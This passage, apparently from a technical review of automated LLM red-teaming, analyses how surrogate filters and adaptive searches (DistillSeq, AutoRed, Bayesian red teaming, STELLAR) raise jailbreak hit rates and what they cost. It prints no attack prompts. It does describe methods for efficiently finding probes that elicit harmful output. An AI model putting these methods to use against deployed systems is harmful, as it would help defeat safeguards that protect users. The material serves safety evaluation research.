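For random word replacement on GPT-3.5, the filter raised the hit rate from 2.2% (odds of 0.0225) to 44.3% (odds of 0.795). Dividing the second odds by the first gives a ratio of about 35. For the language-model generator on GPT-4, the hit rate rose from 23.8% (odds of 0.312) to 52.9% (odds of 1.123), a ratio of about 3.6.

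The table does the same for all nine generators, using hit rates averaged over the four targets. The ratios are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Generator | Hit rate without filter | Hit rate with filter | Implied *R* / *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word replacement | 1.48% | 40.35% | 45 |
| TextFooler | 14.43% | 38.15% | 3.7 |
| DistillSeq, recombined phrases | 23.73% | 49.78% | 3.2 |
| DistillSeq, language model | 32.00% | 58.25% | 3.0 |
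| JailbreakingLLMs | 13.33% | 39.03% | 4.2 |
| GPTFuzzer | 17.88% | 36.88% | 2.7 |
| FuzzLLM | 12.80% | 31.45% | 3.1 |
| MasterKey | 15.98% | 40.30% | 3.5 |
| HouYi | 9.33% | 23.53% | 3.0 |

Eight of the nine ratios lie between 2.7 and 4.2, even though the underlying hit rates vary a great deal. The exception is random word replacement, which probably turns many sentences into nonsense or something harmless that a classifier can easily reject. Most candidates from the other generators look like serious attempts, so they are harder to tell apart. The ratio therefore depends on both the filter and the candidate pool, and a team can make its filter look excellent by testing it on a pool full of candidates that are easy to reject.

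The ratio of 3 or 4 is also well below what one would expect from the classifier's test score. If DeBERTa's 94% agreement meant it correctly classified 94% of hits and 94% of non-hits, the ratio would be 94 to 6, or about 16.

The ratios for random replacement are rough because hits were rare. A rate of 2.2% is 22 hits in 1,000 candidates, and with sampling error alone, the true ratio on GPT-3.5 could be anywhere from about 23 to 57.

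In that row, random replacement on Llama-13B had a hit rate of 0.8%, or eight hits in 1,000 candidates, and the filter raised it to 39.5%. No selection from those 1,000 candidates could give that figure. Passing all eight hits with 12 misses gives 40.0%, passing them with 13 misses gives 38.1%, and passing fewer hits doesn't give 39.5% either. The filtered result must therefore come from a pool larger than 1,000, or from running the probes again. If 1,000 probes passed the filter, 395 of them were hits, and at a base rate of 0.8% it would take at least 49,000 candidates to supply that many. Filtering that many could still be worthwhile, since random replacement takes almost no computation.

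### Why the ratio doesn't reveal recall

A ratio of 3.6 could come from a recall of 90% and a false-pass rate of 25%, from 36% and 10%, or from 9% and 2.5%. The table shows what each pair would mean for the language-model generator on GPT-4, where 1,000 candidates contain 238 hits.

| Recall | False-pass rate | Probes run | Hits found | Hits discarded | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25% | 405 | 214 | 24 | 52.9% |
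| 36% | 10% | 162 | 86 | 152 | 52.9% |
| 9% | 2.5% | 40 | 21 | 217 | 52.9% |

All three filters would produce DistillSeq's published figure, even though the first finds nearly every hit and the last misses nine in ten. Because recall can't exceed 100%, a ratio of 3.6 means the false-pass rate *F* is at most 28%, but it doesn't imply any minimum recall.

Yang and colleagues do not count the hits that their filter threw away, and they don't report how many candidates passed it. The second number would have been enough. Since they had measured the hit rate without the filter, recall would follow from

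recall = share of candidates that pass × hit rate with filter / hit rate without filter.

In the middle row of the table, 16.2% of the candidates pass, and 0.162 × 52.9 / 23.8 gives 36%.

Recall could be low at this ratio. In Broadwater and Broadwater's hidden-failure study, the ratio for the top-ranked tenth of Qwen's clean prompts also works out at 3.6, and recall was only 25%.

### A filter that shows what it missed

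*AutoRed* provides better evidence about rejected probes, because Diao and colleagues also ran some that their filter would have rejected. Their surrogate was a tuned version of Llama 3 8B, a much larger model than DistillSeq's classifiers. To train it, they ran 50,000 prompts on six small models and scored each prompt from 0 to 6 by how many models answered harmfully. The surrogate learned to predict this score from the text alone. They then used it to screen the rest of about two million candidates and kept the 7,162 with a predicted score of 5 or 6.

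To check the scores, they ran 1,000 prompts from each of the lower levels on larger models that had not been used in training. On GPT-4o, the hit rate was 0.6% at score 0, 4.7% at score 1, 37% at score 2, 53% at score 4, 78% at score 5 and 82% at score 6.

Diao and colleagues also report how the scores were distributed in a batch of 100,000 candidates. Multiplying the number of candidates at each score by the hit rate at that score gives an estimate of what different cut-offs would achieve on GPT-4o:

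| Rule | Probes run | Hit rate | Estimated recall | Estimated hits discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run scores 5 and 6 | 373 | 78% | 17% | 1,410 |
| Run scores 2 and above | 1,334 | 52% | 41% | 1,010 |
| Run scores 1 and above | 11,436 | 10% | 69% | 530 |
| Run everything | 100,000 | 1.7% | 100% | 0 |

The strictest rule raises the odds of a hit about 200-fold, far more than DistillSeq's filter did for any generator, but it still misses five hits in six. It finds only about 290 hits, fewer than there are among the candidates that scored 0. Only 0.6% of those candidates succeed, but there are 88,564 of them, which makes about 530 hits.

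The estimate for score 0 is based on roughly six hits in the 1,000 prompts tested, so the strict rule's true recall could be anywhere from about 12% to 21%, which is low either way. Diao and colleagues wanted a compact set of difficult test prompts, so the missed hits hardly matter for their purpose. But a team trying to find out how its model fails would want to know what was in the 1,410 hits the rule missed.

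The surrogate's score became less reliable when Diao and colleagues used it as a target for rewriting prompts. They had 50,000 prompts with a score of 0 rewritten, in three rounds, and kept the new versions that scored 5 or 6. On GPT-4o, these had a hit rate of 57% to 62%, depending on the round, compared with 78% for prompts that scored 5 or 6 without rewriting. Some of the rewriting probably raised a prompt's score without raising its chance of success to match.

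### Tests on newer models

GPT-4o and the other large models in the AutoRed tests date from 2024. Few published tests of filters like these use models from 2025 or 2026, and the closest ones all differ from DistillSeq's design. Broadwater and Broadwater included a 2025 model, Gemma 3n, but looked only for failures among prompts the model had already passed. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier in advance for *NeuronFuzz* and included GPT-OSS-20B among its targets, but the classifier needs access to the target's activations.

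*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) used no trained surrogate. It started from 200 harmful goals, used existing tools to turn them into a pool of candidates, and ran the candidates on four small models. It then kept the 500 that succeeded on the most models. On ten models not used in the selection, these 500 had an average hit rate of 81.8%, compared with 53.1% for 500 chosen at random from the same pool. The odds of a hit were therefore about 4 times as high, close to DistillSeq's ratio. A wider test on 13 models included OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemma 3.

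Selection produced more hits but did not widen the range of harms they covered. At least one probe succeeded on 66.9% of the 200 goals with selection, about the same as the 66.7% with random choice. Coverage in the sense of listed goals attempted, meaning the share of goals with at least one probe in the set, fell from 95% with random choice to 77.5% with selection.

Zhang and colleagues largely fixed this by changing the rule, without changing the surrogate models. The new rule first took the best candidate for each goal, then filled the remaining places with the candidates that had succeeded most often. Every goal then had a probe, and at least one probe succeeded on 81% of the goals. The hit rate fell by 1.5 percentage points to 80.3%, a small loss for that coverage. Any filter that can sort its candidates by topic could use a similar rule.

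Running small models on every candidate gives the filter actual answers to use, which a text classifier never has. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) suggests that answers matter a lot. It tested how well classifiers predict whether an exchange with a model is unsafe when they see the model's answer and when they see only the prompt. The prompt carried a useful signal, but almost all of the best classifier's gain came from the answer. The comparison may slightly understate how well a filter trained only on prompts would do, because all the classifiers were trained on prompts and answers together.

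### When the target changes

A surrogate trained once keeps predicting how the target behaved at the time of training, even if the target later changes. Even a change of settings can matter. In DistillSeq, the language-model generator's filtered hit rate on GPT-4 was 52.9% at a temperature of 1 but only 5.4% at a temperature of 0. Yang and colleagues generated new candidates for each setting, so they may account for some of the difference. The effect in *Comparison requires valid measurement* was far smaller, with the average staying mostly flat. Still, a team that trained its filter at one temperature and tested at another could badly misjudge how many hits to expect.

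New defences are a more common kind of change, and the evidence on them comes from the most recent models in this group. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemma-4-26B with a library of 30 attack types. It is only loosely related to DistillSeq because it ranked whole types rather than individual probes, but its simplest method was also fixed in advance. That method measured how often each type succeeded on 50 requests, then tried the types in order of success rate on a separate benchmark.

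On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the first type tried succeeded for 92% of requests. On GPT-5.2, the first type succeeded for 36%, and at least one of the first five succeeded for 77%. In a second method, a language model adjusted the order for each request, using the old success rates plus descriptions of the attack types and the target. This raised first-try success on GPT-5.2 by only three percentage points when the model had no added defence, but by 19 points with one particular defence in place, because the order that had worked on the undefended model no longer worked as well.

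## How does a filter that learns during the search work?

A filter that learns during the search picks a few probes, runs them on the target, updates its predictions from the results and picks again. Each run produces another labelled example, which a filter trained once in advance would not use to improve. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced a filter that learns this way, called Bayesian red teaming, in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*. Bayesian optimisation is an older method for finding the high points of a function when each evaluation takes a lot of time or resources. Here the function is the judge's score for the target's reply to a given probe.

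### Bayesian red teaming, step by step

The red team starts with a fixed pool of candidates (between 63,000 and a million in the main tests) and a budget of runs, usually 20,000. A judge model scores each reply from −1 to 1, and any score above 0 counts as a hit. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Turn every candidate into an embedding.
2. Run 50 candidates chosen at random and score the replies.
3. Fit a surrogate to the results so far.
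4. Use the surrogate to give every untested candidate a value, which combines its predicted score, the uncertainty of that prediction and its similarity to the hits already found.
5. Run a batch of ten high-value candidates, add their scores to the results and return to step 3.

With a budget of 20,000 runs, steps 3 to 5 repeat 1,995 times.

The surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose prediction for each probe is a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation. It assumes that probes with similar embeddings get similar scores. A function *k*, the kernel, sets how strongly the scores of two probes go together. It is large when their embeddings are close and near zero when they are far apart. Let *T* be the probes run so far, *y* their scores, and μ the score the model expects before it has any results. For a new probe *u*, the predicted mean *m* and variance *s*² are

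*m*(*u*) = μ + *k*(*u*, *T*) *K*⁻¹ (*y* − μ)

*s*²(*u*) = *k*(*u*, *u*) − *k*(*u*, *T*) *K*⁻¹ *k*(*T*, *u*)

where *K* is the table of kernel values for every pair of probes in *T*.

The formulas are easier to read when only one earlier result matters. If that probe scored *y* and its correlation with the new one is ρ, they reduce to

*m* = μ + ρ(*y* − μ)  and  *s* = σ√(1 − ρ²)

where σ is the standard deviation before any results. The prediction moves from μ toward *y* in proportion to the correlation, and the uncertainty shrinks. A candidate unlike anything run so far keeps the mean μ and the full uncertainty σ.

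The time to invert *K* grows with the cube of the number of results, so Lee and colleagues fit the model to at most 1,000 earlier results, picked to be as different from one another as possible.

To choose the next probes, the algorithm subtracts a penalty for similarity. The net score of a probe is *f* − λ*g*, where *f* is the judge's score, *g* is the word overlap between the probe and the hits found so far, and λ sets the price of overlap. Computing the overlap doesn't require running the probe, so the only uncertain part is *f*. The value of a candidate is its expected improvement, meaning the average amount by which its net score would exceed a reference *r*, counting any shortfall as zero. For a bell curve this works out as

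EI = (*m* − λ*g* − *r*) Φ(*z*) + *s* φ(*z*),  with *z* = (*m* − λ*g* − *r*) / *s*

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z* and φ(*z*) is the height of the curve at *z*. A candidate can earn a high value through a high prediction, through high uncertainty, or both.

In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, *r* is the best result so far, so a new result must beat all earlier ones to count as an improvement. That suits a search for a single best point, but a red team wants many hits. Lee and colleagues therefore cap earlier scores at 0 when they calculate *r*, so a new hit counts as an improvement even if earlier replies were more offensive.

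The red team sets a limit on how much the hits may overlap. After each round, the algorithm raises λ by 1% if the overlap exceeds the limit and lowers it by about 1% if the overlap is comfortably below the limit.

### One selection step

Suppose the model predicts a score of −0.6 before any results, with a standard deviation of 0.5 (all figures here are invented). The only earlier result close enough to matter is a hit that scored 0.6. Candidate A is nearly a copy of the hit, with a correlation of 0.9. Candidate B covers a related subject in different words, with a correlation of 0.6. Candidate C covers an unrelated subject, with a correlation of 0.

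For A, the predicted score is −0.6 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 0.48, and the uncertainty is 0.5 × √(1 − 0.81) = 0.22. The earlier hit counts as 0 and overlaps with other hits by 0.4, so the reference *r* is −0.4λ.

| Candidate | Predicted score | Uncertainty | Overlap with hits | Expected improvement, no penalty (λ = 0) | Net prediction at λ = 0.6 | Expected improvement at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
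| A | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.9 | **0.48** | −0.06 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.23 | −0.06 | **0.27** |
| C | −0.60 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.03 | −0.66 | 0.06 |

Without a penalty, A wins easily. At λ = 0.6, A and B have the same net prediction, and B wins because its prediction is more uncertain, so its score could turn out higher. For B, *r* is −0.24, so *z* is 0.18 / 0.40 = 0.45 and the expected improvement is 0.18 × 0.674 + 0.40 × 0.361 = 0.27.

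In the chatbot tests, λ started at 0.3 for the plain version of the method. It would reach 0.6 after about 70 rounds of excessive overlap.

The algorithm first adds the highest-valued candidate to the batch. It then picks the other nine from the 200 candidates with the highest values, each time adding the one whose score is hardest to predict from those already in the batch. A near copy of B would be left out, because its score could largely be predicted from B's.

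### Results on older models

The main target was BlenderBot-3B, a small chatbot by current standards, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. The table gives the hit rate on each of five pools after 20,000 runs, except in the last row, where the target was GPT-3 and the budget was 10,000 runs.

| Pool | Candidates | Random choice | Most offensive-looking first | Surrogate | Surrogate with offensiveness score | Surrogate that also edits probes |
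|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written by Bloom | 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 7.8% | 10.3% | 12.4% | 39.1% |
| Questions written by OPT-66B | 500,000 | 4.2% | 41.5% | 11.4% | 52.5% | 70.8% |
| ConvAI2 dialogues | 116,000 | 1.1% | 4.8% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 44.0% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 63,000 | 2.8% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 7.2% | 41.3% |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 63,000 | 25.2% | 57.2% | 50.2% | 57.5% | 65.2% |
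| Real Toxicity Prompts (GPT-3) | 100,000 | 34.1% | 24.0% | 50.6% | 59.1% | not tested |

The plain surrogate beat random choice on every pool. Its hit rate on ConvAI2 was only 4.3%, but that pool contained few hits. BlenderBot's replies were deterministic in these tests, so each pool contained a fixed set of hits, and the hit rate of random choice gives an estimate of its size. For ConvAI2, 1.1% of 116,000 is about 1,300 hits, so even a perfect filter could have reached only about 6% in 20,000 runs. The surrogate found about 860 hits, a recall of roughly two thirds, in runs covering 17% of the pool.

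The same calculation gives a recall of about 79% on Empathetic Dialogues and 63% on Bot Adversarial Dialogue, where the budget covered almost a third of the pool. It gives 26% on the Bloom questions, where the budget covered only 2%, and 11% on the OPT-66B questions, where it covered 4%. The surrogate's most impressive result was on the Bloom pool, where its hit rate was 13 times that of random choice, but the search still found only about a quarter of the hits there.

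The editing version can replace up to three words in a probe before running it, so it isn't limited to the hits already in the pool. One Gaussian process picks probes that look promising to edit, and another picks the edits. Its 44.0% on ConvAI2 is about seven times what a perfect filter could have reached on the original probes, so its lead over the plain surrogate comes from making new probes, not just from better filtering. It also did better than a language model trained on the pool's hits, which reached 12.0% on the Bloom questions. To find the hits for training that model, all million candidates had to be run first.

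A search that maximises a judge's score may favour probes that the judge wrongly flags. To check for this, Lee and colleagues asked three people to rate each exchange from 500 of the editing version's probes on ConvAI2. The judge had flagged 224 exchanges. A majority of the raters flagged 186, including 131 of those 224, so they confirmed only 58.5% of the judge's hits. Raters confirmed a smaller share for two rival methods (38.2% and 28.1%), which suggests that the search wasn't the main source of the errors. By the raters' count, the editing version's hit rate was 37%, compared with about 10% for each rival.

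Refitting after every batch was practical because the surrogate was small. The whole ConvAI2 run took three hours on one graphics processor, or 13 hours with editing. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) argues that repeatedly retraining larger surrogates during testing can take a great deal of computation. It instead uses a language model as the surrogate, gives it a small random sample of results as examples in its prompt, and doesn't update it again. This removes nearly all of the training computation, but the surrogate's predictions no longer improve with later results.

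### Can a team simply run the most offensive-looking probes?

The simplest filter in the table has no surrogate and needs no results from the target. A classifier scores how offensive each probe sounds, and the team runs the highest scorers. On the OPT-66B questions, this filter had a hit rate of 41.5%, against 11.4% for the plain surrogate. On Real Toxicity Prompts, it did worse than random choice, with 24.0% against 34.1%. The result was similar when the judge measured profanity instead of toxicity (19.4% against 24.1%).

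The judge's scoring method probably explains part of the difference. In the chatbot tests, the judge scored the probe and the reply together, and the same classifier had also ranked the probes. An offensive probe could therefore raise the score whatever the chatbot replied. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the judge scored only GPT-3's continuation, so an offensive probe could not raise the score directly.

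This can explain why the advantage disappeared, but not why the filter did worse than random choice. On that pool, the most offensive-looking prompts led to toxic continuations less often than average prompts did, so the ranking favored less effective prompts.

The classifier's score was still useful as an input to the surrogate. Adding it raised the surrogate's hit rate from 11.4% to 52.5% on the OPT-66B questions, and from 50.6% to 59.1% on Real Toxicity Prompts, where ranking probes by the score alone had been worse than random order. A Gaussian process can learn from the results whether offensive-looking probes do better or worse on a particular target, whereas running the highest scorers first assumes that they do better. The Gaussian process can also learn that mid-range scores do best, as they did for the alarm score in *NeuronFuzz*.

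Ranking by offensiveness also puts harmless-looking probes last, even though many hits can come from them. Lee and colleagues removed every probe that the classifier considered offensive from two of the pools. Probes chosen at random from the rest still had a hit rate of 0.6% on the Bloom questions, down from 0.8%, and 0.8% on ConvAI2, down from 1.1%. If fewer than about a third of the original probes were classified as offensive, most of the hits in both pools came from the inoffensive ones.

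These hits were also harder to find. With the offensiveness score as an extra input, the editing version reached 15.6% on the reduced Bloom pool and 21.2% on the reduced ConvAI2 pool, compared with 41.2% and 45.0% on the full pools. A team that wants to rank by offensiveness should first run a random sample of probes and check whether high-scoring probes succeed more often on its target.

### STELLAR and its successor

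Current search-based testing of language models learns from results differently. In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) presented the original version of the evolutionary search that recombines topics, styles and misspellings. They tested it on six language models for safety, and on two in-car navigation assistants, one an industrial system from BMW. Over 234,000 tests, STELLAR found an average of 2.5 times, and up to 4.3 times, as many failures as the baselines. On the safety tests, its failure rate ranged from 27% on GPT-5-Chat to 80% on Mistral 7B.

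The original search rewarded only failures, so it tended to concentrate on the regions where it had already found the most. In the September 2026 successor, the million-test study described earlier, Sorokin and colleagues added an archive of failures. A new failure enters the archive only if its embedding is far enough from those already there. The search now also aims to find probes far from the archive, and it regularly replaces the least successful probes with new ones.

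One version, STELLAR-D, picks the replacements at random. The other, STELLAR-DS, draws several random candidates for each place and keeps the one furthest from the archive. The table shows the average number of failures found in two hours of safety testing, for three of the six models and for all six together. The last row gives coverage, which is the share of known failure types reached.

| | Original STELLAR | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS | Random search |
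|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91 | 45 | 49 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 216 | 96 | 114 | 77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 155 | 44 | 39 | 21 |
| Average of six models | 207 | 115 | 120 | 77 |
| Coverage of known failure types | 50% | 60% | 58% | 65% |

Seeking variety reduced the number of failures found by more than 40% and raised coverage by eight to ten percentage points. Sorokin and colleagues report no statistically relevant difference in failure counts between the original and the new versions on these tests. That is hard to reconcile with their figures for GPT-4o, where the original averaged 216 failures with a spread of 17 across runs and STELLAR-D averaged 96 with a spread of 9.

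Random search had the highest coverage on safety. In the earlier study, random search also covered more than STELLAR on four of the six models, although STELLAR led on GPT-5-Chat, by 98% to 96%. The newer study tested five systems, including assistants for navigation and car controls. Average coverage across them was 72% for the original STELLAR, 77% for STELLAR-D, and 78% for both STELLAR-DS and random search.

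To measure coverage in the newer study, Sorokin and colleagues pooled the failures found by all methods and clustered them by similarity. They then drew samples of equal size from each method's failures and counted the clusters each sample covered. This compares the variety of failures fairly, but it doesn't show how many clusters each method reached in its two hours. The original STELLAR, with 207 failures, may well have reached more clusters in total than random search did with 77.

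### Where a surrogate would fit

Neither version of STELLAR has a surrogate for the target. The target answers every new probe the search generates, and a judge scores every answer. Both versions remove near-duplicates, and STELLAR-DS skips the replacement candidates closest to its archive. But these choices depend only on how similar a candidate is to earlier probes, not on any prediction of whether it will succeed.

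A surrogate fits most naturally between breeding and running. The search could breed 100 probes instead of 20, have a surrogate score them all, and run only the best 20. If the surrogate worked from the list of features, it could reject a probe before a language model wrote the sentence. A surrogate could also help with replacements in STELLAR-DS by picking the candidate furthest from the archive among those with a reasonable chance of success.

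The gain would depend on how often probes already succeed. A surrogate that triples the odds of success, about what DistillSeq's filter did with most generators, would raise a success rate of 27%, STELLAR's result on GPT-5-Chat, to about 53%. On Mistral 7B, it would raise the rate only from 80% to 92%. The actual gains may be smaller, because a search builds new probes from earlier successes, which makes the good and bad ones harder to tell apart.

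The closest evidence comes from simulators. In *DreamTest*, Xu and colleagues had each method propose 50 test set-ups, then ran them all to count the new failures. Methods without a surrogate did substantially worse than those with one. On the parking agent, a single DreamTest model with its best search algorithm found 10.2 new failures on average, against 5.4 for the best rival surrogate. The best method in every environment combined ten DreamTest models. No search algorithm was best in every environment, so a good surrogate for language models might also need a different algorithm for each target.

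### Exploiting weak spots and exploring for new ones

A filter that learns during the search can choose probes like those that have succeeded (exploitation) or probes from parts of the pool where it has few results (exploration). Exploitation produces more hits now, while exploration provides information that improves later choices and can reveal new weaknesses. Too much exploitation can also leave the surrogate's mistakes uncorrected. If the first few probes on a topic happen to fail, the surrogate lowers its predictions for that topic, and the filter stops choosing such probes, so it gets no new results that could correct the error.

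The search starts with little information about which probes work. In the Bloom pool, where 0.8% of candidates were hits, the chance that 50 random probes include no hits is 0.992⁵⁰, or 67%. The surrogate can still learn from these probes because the judge gives a score rather than just a yes or no, so replies that fall just short of a hit help it identify promising probes. STELLAR also uses a continuous score during its search and applies a yes-or-no judgement only at the end.

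Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, measured the trade-off directly. Their filter screens instructions for the model that writes the probes, one step earlier than most filters. In each round, a small neural network with about 2,200 weights scores 500 candidate instructions. The system uses the highest-scoring one, and the network learns from the result. Each score is drawn at random from a bell curve around the network's prediction, a technique known as Thompson sampling. The curve is wider when the prediction is less certain, so uncertain candidates sometimes score high enough to be chosen.

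One setting controls the width of the curves. The table compares wide curves (exploring), narrow curves (exploiting) and random choice over 10,000 rounds on Llama-3-70B.

| | Random choice | Exploring | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Hit rate | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Different harmful requests behind the hits | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Average similarity of those requests | 0.146 | 0.152 | 0.240 |

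Exploiting produced almost three times as many hits as exploring, but from fewer different requests, averaging more than four hits per request. The pattern was the same on the two other targets, Mistral 7B and Llama-3.3-70B. The 4,500 hits from exploiting may be more useful to a developer who needs many training examples of a known weakness, while the 1,552 from exploring are more useful to one who wants to know what the weaknesses are. Neither adaptive hit rate estimates how often the target fails across the whole pool.

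Zymet and colleagues also tested each trained filter on a target it had not learned from. On Llama-3-70B, the exploiting filter trained on Mistral 7B had a hit rate of 25.4%, well below the 45.0% of the one trained on Llama. The exploring filter trained on Mistral did slightly better on Llama than the one trained there, with 18.4% against 15.5%. On Mistral, the exploiting filter trained on Llama did almost as well as the one trained on Mistral (55.5% against 56.7%), so exploitation does not always make a filter too specialised to reuse.

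*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a more recent Gaussian-process framework from Google DeepMind, handles the two aims in separate steps. It first keeps only the candidates whose predicted score plus β times the uncertainty reaches the threshold for a failure, then runs the most uncertain of them. A larger β lets uncertain candidates through with lower predicted scores.

With the threshold at 0 and no penalty for overlap, the rule with β = 1 gives the three invented candidates totals of 0.70 for A, 0.52 for B and −0.10 for C. C falls below the threshold and drops out, and B goes first because it is less certain than A. With β = 1.5, C's total rises to 0.15, so it qualifies, and it goes first because it is the most uncertain of the three. Expected improvement ranked C last with and without the penalty.

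Huang and colleagues also train the Gaussian process on other models' results before any run on the target, so it already reflects which questions models tend to fail together. When a language model writes new tests, a separate rule picks the topic, favouring topics with many failures so far but giving a bonus to those it has rarely tried. The researchers report two to five times the failure rate of other methods that write tests with a language model, along with more varied failures. These failures were wrong answers to reasoning and mathematics questions, though, and harmful answers may not cluster in the same way.

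## How much compute and human labour does filtering save?

A filter saves compute and labour on the probes it rejects, because the team doesn't have to run them on the target or judge the answers. The team still has to write all the candidate probes, and it also has to train a surrogate and score every candidate with it.

### The cost of one hit

The average cost of a hit has three parts:

cost per hit = *S* / *H* + *g* / (*bR*) + *c* / *h*

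The first part, *S*/*H*, is the setup cost, mostly for running and judging the surrogate's training probes, divided by the number of hits the team goes on to find. The second part, *g*/(*bR*), is the cost per hit of generating and scoring candidates. Each candidate costs *g* and has a chance *bR* (base rate times recall) of being a hit that also passes the filter, so each hit takes 1/(*bR*) candidates on average. The third part, *c*/*h*, is the cost per hit of running and judging probes. Each probe costs *c*, and the hit rate after filtering is *h*, so each hit takes 1/*h* runs on average.

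Without a filter, every candidate is run, and finding one hit takes 1/*b* candidates on average. In the invented pool of 1,000 probes with 40 hits, that is 25 candidates and 25 runs. The filter in that example had a recall of 80% and a hit rate of 25%, so each hit took 31.25 candidates but only four runs. The filter therefore saved 21 runs per hit and required 6.25 more candidates.

Excluding setup costs, a filter saves money only if *g*(1/*R* − 1) is less than *c*(1 − *b*/*h*). In the invented pool, this condition holds if a run costs more than about 0.3 times as much as a candidate.

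By the formula for the hit rate, a filter saves a share (1 − *b*)(1 − *F*/*R*) of the runs needed per hit. When hits are rare, this is close to 1 − *F*/*R*. A filter whose recall is three times its false-pass rate, like DistillSeq's with most generators, can therefore save at most two thirds of the runs per hit, however rare the hits are.

Low recall increases spending on candidates, because the team has to generate more of them to replace the hits the filter discarded. The AutoRed results on GPT-4o show how large this effect can be. The table applies the cost model to the four cut-offs discussed earlier, counting the cost of one run and judgement as 1 and ignoring setup.

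| Rule | Candidates per hit | Runs per hit | Cost per hit if a candidate costs 0.001 | Cost per hit if a candidate costs 0.1 | Cost per hit if a candidate costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run scores 5 and 6 | 345 | 1.3 | **1.6** | 36 | 346 |
| Run scores 2 and above | 145 | 1.9 | 2.1 | **16** | 147 |
| Run scores 1 and above | 85 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 18 | **95** |
| Run everything | 59 | 59 | 59 | 65 | 118 |

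The strictest rule has by far the highest hit rate, but it uses the fewest resources per hit only when candidates take almost none to produce. If producing a candidate takes as many resources as running it, the strictest rule uses about three times as many per hit as no filter, so choosing a cut-off by hit rate alone can easily increase the resources needed per hit.

### What generating and scoring cost in practice

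Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025), in *How Toxic Can You Get?*, timed each step of a search. Their tool, EvoTox, has a language model rewrite a question in five ways, runs all five on the target, keeps the one with the most toxic reply and repeats this for ten rounds. The targets were small models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. A typical reply took about ten seconds, and judging it with an online toxicity classifier took about a tenth of a second.

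In EvoTox, writing the new versions of a prompt added an average of 22% to the testing time on Mistral 7B, 27% on Llama 3 8B and 35% on Vicuna 13B. EvoTox has no surrogate, but these figures can be used to estimate how much time one could save. If a surrogate picked the best two of the five versions, the search would avoid 60% of the runs but save only 44% to 49% of the time, because the language model would still have to write all five.

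DistillSeq's filter more than doubled the hit rate of its language-model generator on GPT-4. If writing a candidate took 22% to 35% as long as running and judging it, the filter would need a recall of at least 29% to 39% to save time.

STELLAR reports a larger search, in which Sorokin and colleagues ran more than 234,000 tests in just over 24 days. Each test took about nine seconds on average, including one or two for the judge. They don't report separate times for writing and running probes. If writing took the same share of the time as in EvoTox, running and judging took 18 to 20 of the 24 days.

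That still leaves enough writing time to cancel out the benefit of a filter. Suppose STELLAR wrote five candidates for every one it ran, as suggested earlier. Each run would take 1.7 to 2.0 times as long because of the extra writing. With a surrogate that tripled the odds of success, the search would find 1.9 times as many failures per run on GPT-5-Chat, so it would roughly break even. On Mistral 7B it would find only about 1.15 times as many per run, so it would find failures more slowly than without the filter. Scoring the list of features instead of the finished sentence would avoid the problem, since STELLAR would write only the probes selected to run.

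Scoring is expensive when the surrogate is itself a large model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a safeguard at Anthropic that has the same cost structure as a filter. A cheaper classifier screens every exchange between a user and Claude, and a more expensive one checks only those that look suspicious. In one version, the cheaper classifier cost about a third as much to run as the other and passed on about 10% of exchanges. Skipping the other 90% reduced the total cost by about 57% compared with running the expensive classifier on everything, and screening made up 77% of the cost that remained.

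The next version screened exchanges using Claude's own activations, which took almost no extra compute to read because Claude had already produced them. It passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and total compute fell roughly eightfold. A red team would need more compute to get its scores this way, because the target would first have to process every candidate.

Scoring also takes more compute when the surrogate answers every question several times. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use ten answers per question in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, which aims to estimate a model's average score rather than find failures. The surrogate's answers determine how many questions of each kind an expert should label. Across four sets of questions, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision.

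In one test, with GPT-5.4 Nano as the surrogate for GPT-5.4, 22 labels were enough where 30 would otherwise have been needed. Saving those eight labels took 1,980 surrogate answers, or about 250 per label. In the other three tests, each label saved took between about 540 and 3,600 surrogate answers. That may be worthwhile if a label takes an hour of a specialist's time, but not if an automated judge can provide it for a cent. The tests used questions with known answers, so they don't show how much filtering would save for harmful output.

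### DistillSeq's fivefold saving

Yang and colleagues claim that DistillSeq cuts the cost of testing GPT-4 about fivefold. As a baseline, they reran attacks from another study, which took 17,000 queries, costing about $300, to produce 121 violations. DistillSeq produced the same number of violations with 240 queries, costing about $4. Labelling 4,000 training prompts cost another $48 and renting a graphics processor for an hour cost $0.35, bringing the total to $52.35.

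The calculation is correct, but the two methods differ in their generator as well as in the filter. The other study's prompts had a hit rate of 0.7%, while DistillSeq's language-model generator had a hit rate of 23.8% on GPT-4 without a filter. At that rate, 121 violations would take about 508 queries and cost about $9. Nearly all of the saving comes from the better generator, and adding the filter raises the cost from $9 to $52.35.

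| Method | Queries for 121 violations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from another study, no filter | 17,000 | $300 |
| DistillSeq's generator, no filter | 508 | $9 |
| DistillSeq with filter, one run per training prompt | 4,240 | $52.35 |
| DistillSeq with filter, ten runs per training prompt | 40,240 | $484.35 |

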